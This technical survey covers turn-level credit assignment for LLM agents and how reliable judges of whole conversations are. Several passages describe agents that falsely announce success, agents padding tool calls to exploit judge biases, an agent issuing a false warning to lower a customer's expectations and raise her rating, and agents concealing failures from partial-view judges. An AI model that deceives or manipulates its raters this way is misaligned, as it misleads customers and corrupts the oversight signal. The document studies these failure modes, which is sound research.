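### The turn scores inside a DPO-trained model

The loss in trajectory-level DPO sums the term β log(π/π_ref) over the agent's turns, and each turn's term can serve as its score. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains what these terms mean when each token is treated as a separate choice, and much the same argument applies to turns.

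It starts from the equation behind M-DPO, β log(π*/π_ref) = Q − V. If choosing y in state x always leads to the same next state x′, then Q is the immediate reward plus the value of x′, which gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) + V(x') - V(x)$$

A turn's score is therefore its own reward plus the change in value that it causes. Checking the refund rules at turn three earns no reward, but it makes a good outcome for the customer more likely, so its score is positive. When the scores are added up over a whole conversation, the values cancel except for the starting value, which both conversations in a pair share. This method, called potential-based shaping, moves reward from the turn where it arrives to the turn that made it likely, without changing which policy is best.

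The argument assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the ideal policy. It also assumes that each choice leads to only one possible next state. This is true of tokens, because the next state is the same text with one more token, but not of turns when customers are unpredictable. Luck then distorts the scores, as in M-DPO.

### Does a correct total guarantee correct parts?

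Suppose a judge scores a correct ending 1 and a wrong one 0, and a perfect learner has seen enough verdicts on every way the kettle conversation could end. Only one set of log-ratios then fits, because the policy's probabilities at each turn must add up to one. But these log-ratios describe the ideal agent, not the current one, and the ideal agent depends on β. The table compares them with the true advantages. (The first two turns score zero throughout.)

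| Turn | True advantage | Log-ratio score, β = 1 | Log-ratio score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check the rules | +0.28 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| A: correct close | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| B: rash promise | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| B: false confirmation | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.84 |

In every column, A's total is one point higher than B's, apart from rounding. With β = 1, the scores are close to the true advantages. With β = 0.1, the false confirmation gets almost all the blame. This is because the ideal agent would take back nearly every rash promise, so making one would do little harm. The current agent takes back only two in ten, and for this agent the promise is the more serious mistake.

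Real data constrain the scores even less, because verdicts that only compare A with B are consistent with many ways of dividing the one-point difference among the turns. Correct totals therefore guarantee correct turn scores only if the totals are correct for every possible conversation, and even then the turn scores are those for an ideal agent.

### iStar

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use log-ratios as turn scores in a method called iStar. Each training step works as follows:

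1. The agent attempts each task eight times, and a checker or an LLM judge separates the better attempts from the worse ones.
2. A second model, the implicit reward model, trains on pairs of these attempts with trajectory-level DPO. The reference policy is the agent's previous version.
3. Each turn gets the score β log(π_φ/π_old), where π_φ is the implicit reward model, π_old is the agent's previous version and β is 0.05.
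4. The agent learns from the sum of two advantages:

$$A(\text{turn}) = A^{E}(\text{trajectory}) + \alpha\, A^{S}(\text{turn})$$

A^E is the usual GRPO advantage. A^S is the turn's score minus the mean score of all turns in the group, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The weight α is 1.

iStar still penalises harmless turns in a failed conversation because it adds turn credit to trajectory credit instead of replacing it. In the group with three good kettle conversations and one bad one, GRPO gives every turn of the bad one an advantage of −1.73. Even if the turn scores equalled the true advantages, iStar would give −1.92 to the harmless request for an order number, compared with −4.39 to the rash promise and −3.10 to the false confirmation.

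Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a board and pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They mostly combined iStar with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the others. The table shows success rates in percent for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three runs.

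| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| PRIME (a score for every token) | 81.5 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

The improvement over RLOO is large on both tests. The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs.

The VisualSokoban gain is harder to interpret. The agent was a vision model, but the implicit reward model started from a text-only model. It presumably had to judge each move from what the agent wrote about the board. The two models also differed before any training, so their log-ratios did not start at zero, although DPO assumes they do.

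The third test, SOTOPIA, is the closest to ordinary conversation. Two agents with private goals talk to each other, and GPT-4o rates how well each achieved its goal from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, a Llama 3.1 8B agent trained with iStar scored 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself, compared with 7.92 for GRPO, and 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, compared with 6.68. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of GRPO's scores. Training the agent directly on fresh preference pairs with trajectory-level DPO gave only 6.68 when it talked to a copy of itself, so the pairs worked much better as a supplement to the outcome scores.

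Other experiments, each a single run on WebShop, varied parts of the method. The full method had a success rate of 89.1%, and RLOO alone reached 76.6%. Scoring tokens instead of turns gave 82.0%, and adding the turn scores to the outcome before computing advantages gave 81.3%. The results depended heavily on α. Success fell to 84.4% at 0.8 and 85.9% at 1.2, and at 0.5 and 2 it was only a few points above RLOO. Adding a KL penalty to the full method lowered success to 82.8%.

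None of these experiments tests whether the turn scores are accurate. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, called the scores unbiased estimates of each action's contribution. But the proof shows only that the scores add up to the right total, and the later version leaves it out.

A result in the earlier version suggests another explanation for iStar's success. If the turn scores were the only reward, each update would move the agent towards the implicit reward model. That model is a policy trained with trajectory-level DPO, so iStar resembles GRPO with an extra pull towards a DPO-trained agent. This pull could improve task success even if the scores divided credit badly among the turns.

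### A critic that sees the solution

A model can judge a turn more easily if it knows what the agent is supposed to find out. Zhou and colleagues built SWEET-RL on this idea and tested it on their own benchmark, ColBench, where an agent works with a simulated person for up to ten rounds.

In the programming tasks, the agent gets a short description of a Python function that omits many details, such as how to handle unusual inputs. It can ask about them, and an LLM that sees the reference code answers briefly. The agent succeeds only if its final program passes ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the agent submits drafts of a web page, and the simulated person describes how they differ from a reference page. The score is the similarity between images of the final page and the reference. Each kind of task has 10,000 training examples.

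Training uses recorded conversations only. The team pairs a better and a worse conversation about the same task and trains a turn-level advantage function on them:

$$A_\theta(x,y,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x, y^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x, y^{<l}, c)}$$

Here L is the number of tokens in turn y, and c is the reference solution, which the agent never sees. The function learns to make the sum over the better conversation larger than the sum over the worse one. It is an implicit reward like iStar's, except that it averages over tokens and reads c. (For web pages, the team used a vision model that outputs a number directly.)

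The agent then samples 16 possible replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The function ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half. This step needs no further conversations.

Zhou and colleagues prove that in a predictable environment, true advantages predict the same verdicts as the rewards do. In the kettle example, the advantages add up to +0.38 in A and −0.62 in B, and the difference of 1 equals the difference in results. But the proof holds for the advantages of any policy, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the function has learned the advantages of the current agent or those of a very different one.

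The table gives results in percent for agents based on Llama 3.1 8B. The web-page column shows how often the agent's page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

| Training | Programs that pass all tests | Web pages closer than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |

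SWEET-RL's 40.4% on programming equals GPT-4o's result. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama learning from the small model's conversations, SWEET-RL reached 45.6% and DPO 41.8%.

Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL solved only 31.2% of the programming tasks, fewer than DPO, which does not divide the credit, so dividing a verdict with too little information can be worse than leaving it whole. SWEET-RL also needs plenty of data, since it did worse than DPO when both had 3,000 training conversations. When the team did not divide by the number of tokens, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

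Zhou and colleagues also tested the turn scores more directly. An untrained agent proposed several replies at each turn, and the advantage function chose which one to send. The agent solved more tasks as the number of proposed replies grew. The advantage function also did better than three alternatives: the same function without the reference, a model trained to predict success, and an LLM judge that read the reference. A reply's length and format easily skewed the judge's choices.

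This is better evidence than a higher score after training, because the function's choices directly affected the outcome. But some of the benefit could come from the last turn, where a function with access to the reference code can pick the program most like it. Letting the function choose the questions while the agent chooses its own final program would test whether the function can identify useful questions.

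### Learning values for turns and tokens together

The critic in Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), *VETTA*, has no hidden information and needs no pairs. It predicts the final result from the conversation so far, and the actual result corrects its predictions. It makes one prediction before each turn and another before each token within the turn. Comparing the predictions with what happened gives advantages at both levels, which VETTA combines for token j of turn k:

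$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Big(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \text{mean}_k\big(A^{\text{token}}\big)\Big)$$

Subtracting the mean lets the token advantages shift credit between the turn's tokens without changing the turn's overall credit.

With Qwen2.5 7B, VETTA completed 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. Turn-PPO, which learns values only for turns, reached 94.3% on ALFWorld, and a version of PPO that learns values only for tokens reached 74.8% on WebShop. The gains were larger with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where VETTA beat the best alternative by 5.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Each result comes from one trained model tested three times, so the figures do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

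To see what each kind of credit added, Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on WebShop in several ways, once each.

| Credit used to train the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Token advantages | 67.4% |
| Turn advantages | 59.8% |
| Turn advantages, with a critic that learns only turn values | 68.0% |
| Both, simply added | 55.0% |
| Both, with the mean subtracted | 72.8% |

Combining the two levels helped only when the token advantages could not change the turn's total. The benefit also depended on α, which the team set separately for each benchmark. On WebShop, reducing α from 3 to 1 lowered success from 73.8% to 59.7%. On ALFWorld, raising it from 1 to 3 lowered success from 91.9% to 79.8%.

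The token credit may not reflect what each token contributed. With VETTA's settings, if the only reward comes at the end, subtracting the mean cancels the actual result and leaves the critic's average prediction for the turn minus its prediction just before the token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not identify the effect of replacing a token. In one successful ALFWorld run, the agent picked up a book, and the word "from" in its command lost 0.695 of credit, even though the command needs that word.

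VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Agents trained with this small critic also did better than those trained with a full-size one, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the small critic's predictions are.

### Credit from a known answer

Search tasks usually have a short correct answer that a developer can use to judge each step in hindsight. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) credits a tool call if it makes the correct answer easier to predict. TreeHCA scores turns in a similar way to decide where to branch, whereas TRACE uses the scores directly as rewards.

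After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads everything so far and calculates ℓ, the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + ε, where ε is a small constant, and the credit for call k is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, wherever the search started. Using the raw change in ℓ as the credit would give some very different calls similar scores. In one pair of calls, ℓ rose by almost the same amount, from −5.12 to −1.57 in the first and from −10.66 to −7.11 in the second. The first call closed a much larger share of its gap, so it gets a credit of 1.18, compared with 0.41 for the second. The credits in a run add up to the log of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent cannot earn more by padding its search with useless calls.

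Some useful calls don't raise the probability immediately. For example, a search may return only links, and the answer appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two, giving later calls less weight. In one run, the agent had to find InfluxData's earlier name. Its sixth call, a reworded search, returned the answer, Errplane. The second row below shows the published credits, and the third shows them after averaging.

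| Tool call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at this call | +1.18 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.14 | +0.43 | +5.44 | +0.02 |
| With look-ahead | +0.39 | −0.15 | −0.01 | +1.51 | +1.97 | +3.03 | +0.02 |

The fourth call now gets nearly four times as much credit as the first, although the first brought the answer closer and the fourth did not. Looking ahead helps when one call makes the next possible, but it also rewards calls that merely came shortly before a good one.

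TRACE adds the outcome to the credit of the last few calls, multiplies the credits by 0.2 and adds them to GRPO's usual advantage. The agents trained on synthetic search questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter agent scored 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. TRACE also beat GRPO with both models on three tests that used live web search.

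These results come from single runs, as do the tests of TRACE's design. In those tests, the smaller agent scored 32.4% with the raw change in ℓ and 35.5% with the log-ratio. Looking too far ahead lowered its score to 28.9%, below GRPO's.

The credits also depend on how the frozen model interprets the evidence. In a failed run, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a certain surname. It searched an incomplete page for the name, found no match and mistakenly took that as proof that none of the women had it. The search received a credit of −4.05, although its result was accurate.

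Like TreeHCA, TRACE needs a reference answer, which ordinary conversations often lack. In the kettle example, a developer could use "store credit" as the reference answer, but then the model would be rewarded for mentioning store credit and not for calming an angry customer. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short, checkable answers and say that program code and open-ended requests may need another measure of progress.

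*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent itself identify which turns mattered. When a search grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that held important evidence. The method then compares citations across attempts at the same task. A cited turn in a successful attempt normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does, but it gets no extra credit if a failed attempt also cites a similar turn. Cited turns that recur only in failed attempts can get a larger penalty.

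This method needs a reference answer only to decide whether an attempt succeeded, so a judge's verdicts could replace it. But like GiGPO, it requires similar turns to recur. Every turn also keeps at least its full share of the trajectory's advantage, even a harmless turn in a failed conversation.

### Which methods fit which task?

| Method | What it needs | Extra computation | Evidence about the turn scores |
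|---|---|---|---|
| iStar | Better and worse attempts at the same task | Training a second model alongside the agent | Task success only |
| SWEET-RL | Pairs of conversations and a reference solution | Training a critic, then scoring 16 replies per turn | Task success, and a test of choosing replies |
| VETTA | A numerical result for each attempt | Training a two-layer critic | Task success only |
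| TRACE | A short correct answer | One pass of a frozen model over each attempt | Task success, run totals and ten selected examples |
| Self-Credit | Several attempts with similar turns | Writing summaries with citations | Task success, and whether cited turns relate to the correct answer |

iStar is the most direct fit for a team that has only a judge's preferences between conversations. SWEET-RL can also learn from such preferences, but without a reference solution it did worse than plain DPO. VETTA would first need a reward model to turn the preferences into numbers.

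The published scores do not show which method is best. Most of the gap between VETTA's 76.0% on WebShop and iStar's 86.5% probably comes from differences in set-up, because GiGPO, with the same base model, scores 75.2% in the VETTA paper and 84.1% in the iStar paper. Self-Credit's and TRACE's results on BrowseComp-Plus are not directly comparable either, because Self-Credit's agents trained on 747 of the benchmark's questions and were tested on the other 83, while TRACE's agents trained on questions from outside it. With Qwen3 8B, Self-Credit's lead of 8.5 points over its strongest rival amounts to about seven of the 83 test questions.

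### Checking the scores themselves

Better task success is only indirect evidence that a method divides credit correctly. Adding turn scores also changes the size of the updates and how much the agent explores. A simple control would be to shuffle the scores among the turns of each conversation and train again. If the agent did just as well, the division of credit could not explain the gain. The iStar and VETTA experiments do not include this control.

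Tao and colleagues compared TRACE's credits with results on 830 search attempts. An attempt's total credit had a correlation of 0.71 with success, compared with 0.60 for totals based on raw changes. But TRACE's total depends only on where the attempt began and ended, so the correlation would be the same even if all the credit had gone to the wrong calls.

A developer could test the scores properly by restarting from 100 chosen turns, running 64 continuations from just before each turn and 64 from just after it, and comparing the change in success rate with the turn's score. Each measured change would have a standard error of at most 0.09. That is too imprecise to rank turns that hardly matter, but it would show whether a developer can use the scores to find the important ones. The test would take 12,800 partial attempts, fewer than the 19,200 full attempts VETTA used to train a single agent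 on ALFWorld.

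## How reliable are judgements of whole conversations?

Dividing a verdict correctly among the turns doesn't help if the verdict is wrong. At the end of conversation B, the agent confirms a refund that the shop will never send. A judge who has the refund rules can see the problem, but one who reads only the transcript may see a thankful customer and prefer B. Every training method passes such mistakes on to the agent, and the harm depends on whether they are random or systematic.

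### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a share p of careful judges would prefer A, but each judge accidentally picks the wrong conversation with probability e. The share of verdicts for A is then

$$p_{\text{observed}} = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With e = 0.2, a preference of 80% shows up as 68%. A still wins, but its lead over 50% has shrunk to 0.6 of the true size, so a developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many verdicts to detect it. More data averages out this kind of label noise. (It does make large differences in quality look smaller than they are, however many verdicts the developer collects.)

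More data does not remove a bias. Suppose judges add b points to any conversation in which the agent closes by announcing that everything is settled, as it does in B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - b\big)$$

If A is one point better and b is 1.5, the judges pick B 62% of the time. Collecting ten thousand verdicts instead of a hundred would only make the developer more certain, mistakenly, that B is better.

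Extra judges have the same limitation. If three judges each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But three judges that all favour good news too much tend to be wrong about the same conversations.

### Rating turns or whole conversations

Most research on how people judge whole conversations has used chatbots. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, showed crowdworkers two complete conversations side by side and asked them to choose between the two chatbots, for example by saying which they would rather talk to for a long time. The wording of the question affected how much people agreed. When about 20 people compared a human with a repetitive chatbot, the best wording led 87% to agree on which was more interesting, but only 70% agreed on which was "more boring to talk to". That gap amounts to three or four people, and all of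 them read the same hand-picked pair of conversations.

The team also tested whether choosing between conversations detects more differences than rating each one on a scale. With chatbots that discussed encyclopedia topics, choices showed a significant difference in engagingness for 8 of 10 pairs of speakers, and ratings for 6. With small talk, choices showed a significant difference for only 3 of 9 pairs, and ratings for 5. But when people compared conversations that each chatbot had with a copy of itself, their choices showed a significant difference for all 9.

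That gain in sensitivity came with a bias. One chatbot beat three others in conversations with people, but when it talked to itself, it quickly broke down and lost to every other chatbot. More comparisons of chatbots talking to themselves would have confirmed this second ranking, which users would never have noticed.

Judges' choices between conversations with people ranked all the speakers in one consistent order of engagingness. The choices did not show the circular preferences that motivate methods like MTPO, at least when averaged over many judges.

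Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared the formats directly in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a bot, with six messages from each side. In one format, they chose between two bots' replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In another, they rated each reply and then the whole conversation. Other workers read two finished conversations and chose between them. The table shows how often each format's preference judgements favoured the bot that the team expected to be better.

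| How the weaker bot differed | Choose between replies | Choose between conversations | Rate each reply | Rate the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing between replies was best at exposing the bot with no dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. The 93% is partly due to the team crediting each conversation to the bot that won more of its turns. Counted turn by turn, the figure is 82%, still well above the others. People who only read the finished conversations seem to have missed much of the nonsense. Asked which bot sounded more human, they picked the better one just 54% of the time.

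Both side-by-side formats detected the difference in length, probably because it is easy to see when two replies or conversations are next to each other. The study doesn't show whether people found the longer replies more useful or were just biased towards length. For the smaller model, each bot received only about 68 ratings of whole conversations, so the differences between formats are too small to rank them.

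Smith and colleagues also found that ratings of later replies predicted the final rating better than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that people give too much weight to what they read last. This would be a serious bias when judging agents. In B, for example, the decisive mistake comes at turn three, but the last message sounds helpful.

### Judging the result or the decisions

Even an attentive judge has to decide what "better" means. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward in each conversation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available:

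$$\text{regret} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[V^*(x_h) - Q^*(x_h,y_h)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A\big)$$

V* is the value of a state, and Q* the value of a turn, if the best possible agent takes over from there. A turn has no regret if no other choice had a better expected result, regardless of what happened afterwards.

Suppose now that luck alone determines how the refund case ends after turn three. If the agent checks the rules, the connection fails one time in ten before the customer can read the answer. If it promises a refund, eight customers in ten leave at once, and the other two ask about the rules, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Even the best agent then scores 0.9 after checking the rules and 0.2 after promising a refund.

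| | Conversation D | Conversation E |
|---|---|---|
| Turn three | Checks the rules | Promises a refund |
| What happens next | The connection fails | The customer asks about the rules, and the agent corrects itself |
| Final score | 0 | 1 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.7 |

A judge who compares results prefers D 27% of the time, while a judge who compares regret prefers it 67% of the time. When two complete conversations start from the same state, the two kinds of judge can disagree only if replies are partly unpredictable.

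What judges compare also affects whether M-DPO's loss, which leaves out luck, is correct. If they compare regret under the KL-penalized objective, luck doesn't affect their verdicts and the loss is exact. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which uses regret in this way to train a policy directly on preferences.

Judging results can also hide whether a risk was worth taking. Suppose an agent can play safe and score 0, or take a gamble that scores +11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking because it averages +0.5, but if the prize were +9, it would average −0.5 and be a mistake. A judge who always prefers the higher score ranks a win above playing safe and a loss below it in both cases, so even unlimited verdicts don't reveal whether to gamble. Under Bradley–Terry, only disagreement among the judges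 reveals the size of the prize. A judge who compares regret would favour gambling in the first case and playing safe in the second.

To find out what people really do, Knox and colleagues taught crowdworkers a game in which a delivery van earns money by reaching its destination and loses money by hitting sheep. Fifty people made 1,812 choices between short clips. The regret model gave their actual choices an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published losses.)

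The regret model's advantage is small, and the game was fully predictable, so it did not test how people judge an unlucky ending. The model did better because people also cared about where each clip left the van. In complete conversations about the same task, that difference disappears. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. A shop that wants its agent to check the rules should therefore tell judges to ignore a failed connection.

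### How well do LLM judges agree with experts?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as shopping and updating work schedules. Six experts decided whether each attempt had succeeded. When two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time. No LLM judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge called successful had failed.

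Rules written for each task had a precision of 83.8%, but they identified only 55.9% of the real successes. For example, one rule required the name of a national park and rejected an answer that gave the name in a full sentence.

These errors favoured some agents over others, so they distort comparisons between them. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
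|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

Experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen, but the LLM judge and the rules both ranked Qwen higher. A few tasks could change the order. The judges made errors partly because they accepted the agent's account of its own work. In one attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success.

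*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied a similar problem in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent closed by claiming success, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. Five LLM judges were asked to distinguish these false successes from real ones. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a judge correctly ranks a false success against a real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best score across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from a judge that was not shown the final message. The same judge scored 0.58 with the message included, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.63 when told exactly what the task required.

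The judges were also harder on honest agents. An agent that admits it can't do a task and an agent that falsely claims success have both failed. But in 70% to 82% of comparisons between the two, the judges were more confident that the honest agent had failed, so the false claim would usually win in a preference pair. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, and roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts changed. This is the best evidence that the wording itself matters, because nothing else in the conversation had changed.

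Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judges on 1,171 pairs of whole trajectories. The best one picked the right trajectory 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team deliberately made many of the worse trajectories look plausible, so judges may do better on ordinary pairs. A panel of LLMs supplied the correct answers. On a sample of the pairs, two people agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the kind of task. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

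Judges' accuracy was fairly stable for pairs of trajectories totalling under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. No single trajectory in the collection reached 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can have passed 32,000, and the results at that length are uncertain. Computer-use agents produce much longer records. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judging a single run can mean sending hundreds of screenshots in one request, which worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

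Judges can also favour longer records. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. An agent in training could exploit this preference. Advani found that judges who saw only a list of an agent's actions similarly treated long, complicated lists as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read information and changed nothing.

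The order in which a judge reads two trajectories can also affect its verdict. Wang, Hu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first trajectory then scores 50%, so order can't favour either side, but the average doesn't show how often order changed a verdict. A developer could also judge training pairs in both orders and discard those where the verdict changes. In the ACUTE-Eval experiments, people chose left and right almost equally often when the same chatbot was on both sides.

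Some recent papers report much better agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), an LLM judge with a list of explicit criteria agreed with people on 97% of verdicts about whether phone agents had completed their tasks, with a kappa of 0.94. *ParaAgent* (2026) used an LLM judge's verdicts as a training reward, and those verdicts matched human labels 89% of the time on answer quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on usefulness. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a judge notes on what to look for and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on separate parts of tasks, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

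Specific criteria probably help, since it is easier to check whether an agent booked the right table than whether a conversation went well. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the full task description barely helped Advani's judges. Those judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better. High overall agreement can also hide a bias. If a judge is wrong about only 3% of conversations but nearly all of these end with a false claim of success, training will still push the agent towards such claims. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests of tool-using agents for reporting only overall agreement. A better check would compare the judge's errors on confident and honest endings, on long and short runs, and when the two conversations are shown in either order.

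### Learning from what users keep

Real use provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a transcript. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between users and the coding agent OpenHands. They divided each conversation into segments. A segment runs from a user's request until the agent declares that it has finished, and the user's next message starts a new one.

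The team observed two outcomes. The first was whether the project accepted the pull request, a proposed set of code changes. Every segment that contributed to the request gets the same label, even if the user later replaced its code. The second was code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}$$

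This gives each segment its own result, but only 4% of the 151,837 segments had a survival label and only 6% had a label for the pull request.

To learn from the rest, the team defined 24 features, which they call rubrics. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, and others describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features in every segment without access to the outcome. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features and, where available, the outcome.

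The table gives two measures of each critic. The first is its AUC for predicting the real outcome it was trained on. The second is how often the critic picked a successful attempt from eight attempts at a task in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. This measure covers the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Training | AUC on real outcomes | Success, best of eight |
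|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% |
| Pull requests | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Pull requests and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and rubrics, best version | 0.69 | 73.8% |

A critic trained only on automatic tests did no better than chance at predicting what real users would keep. Rubrics clearly improved the choice among eight attempts. For predicting real outcomes, they helped the best survival critic but hurt the pull-request critic. Two other ways of combining rubrics with survival labels scored 0.51 and 0.54, well below the critic without rubrics.

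Rubrics may also reduce a critic's bias towards particular models. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it did 8.1 points worse than random. It may have learned to recognise the habits of particular models instead of good work. With rubrics, the best critic beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 points for Opus.

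There is less evidence that the critic's scores are good enough for training. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of segments chosen in different ways. The original model solved 46.6% of 500 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments chosen by the critic, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had fully survived. Training on the critic's choices led to only six more solved tasks than the original model, so the improvement may be due to chance.

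Real outcomes are biased too. A busy reviewer may leave good code unmerged, and a careless user may keep bad code. More data will average out such accidents if they are unrelated to what the agent did. But users may be more likely to keep bad code when the agent describes it confidently. Survival labels also cover only segments that changed code, so a segment in which the agent correctly advised the user to change nothing gets no label, however many conversations the developer collects.

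## What unwanted behaviour can whole-conversation feedback teach?

Training an agent on final verdicts makes it more likely to do whatever earns a good verdict. Usually that means serving the customer better, but the agent can also earn one by changing how the customer judges the conversation. User ratings are especially vulnerable to this because the agent spends the whole conversation talking to the person who will give the rating.

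In conversation A, the agent checks the rules and offers store credit for the kettle. Suppose customers rate a conversation by how much better they did than they expected. The credit is worth 3 points to this customer, but she hoped for a refund worth 4, so her rating is −1. Conversation F is the same except that the agent adds a false warning when it asks for the order number in the first turn. It says that the shop turns down most such requests and that she will probably get nothing. She now expects only 1 point, so she rates the conversation +2. Under Bradley–Terry, F beats A 95% of the time, even though she received the same credit and was worried needlessly.

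Trajectory-level DPO would then make the warning more likely. Better credit assignment would make the problem worse, because a method that restarted the conversation at turn one would correctly attribute the higher rating to the warning. A judge who compared only the two opening messages would probably reject the warning, since it raises the rating only through a later turn, whereas flattery pleases people immediately.

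### Hiding things from the judge

An agent can also win by concealment. In conversation B, it confirms a refund that the shop will never send, and the customer can't see the shop's payment records. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of situation. (This is a different Lang from the one who worked on MTPO.) They assume that the judge sees only part of a trajectory τ, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges by the score she expects:

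$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \text{belief}(o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

Here o(τ) is what the judge sees of conversation τ, G is the true score, and G_obs is the score the judge infers from o(τ). Even with unlimited verdicts, ordinary preference training produces the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

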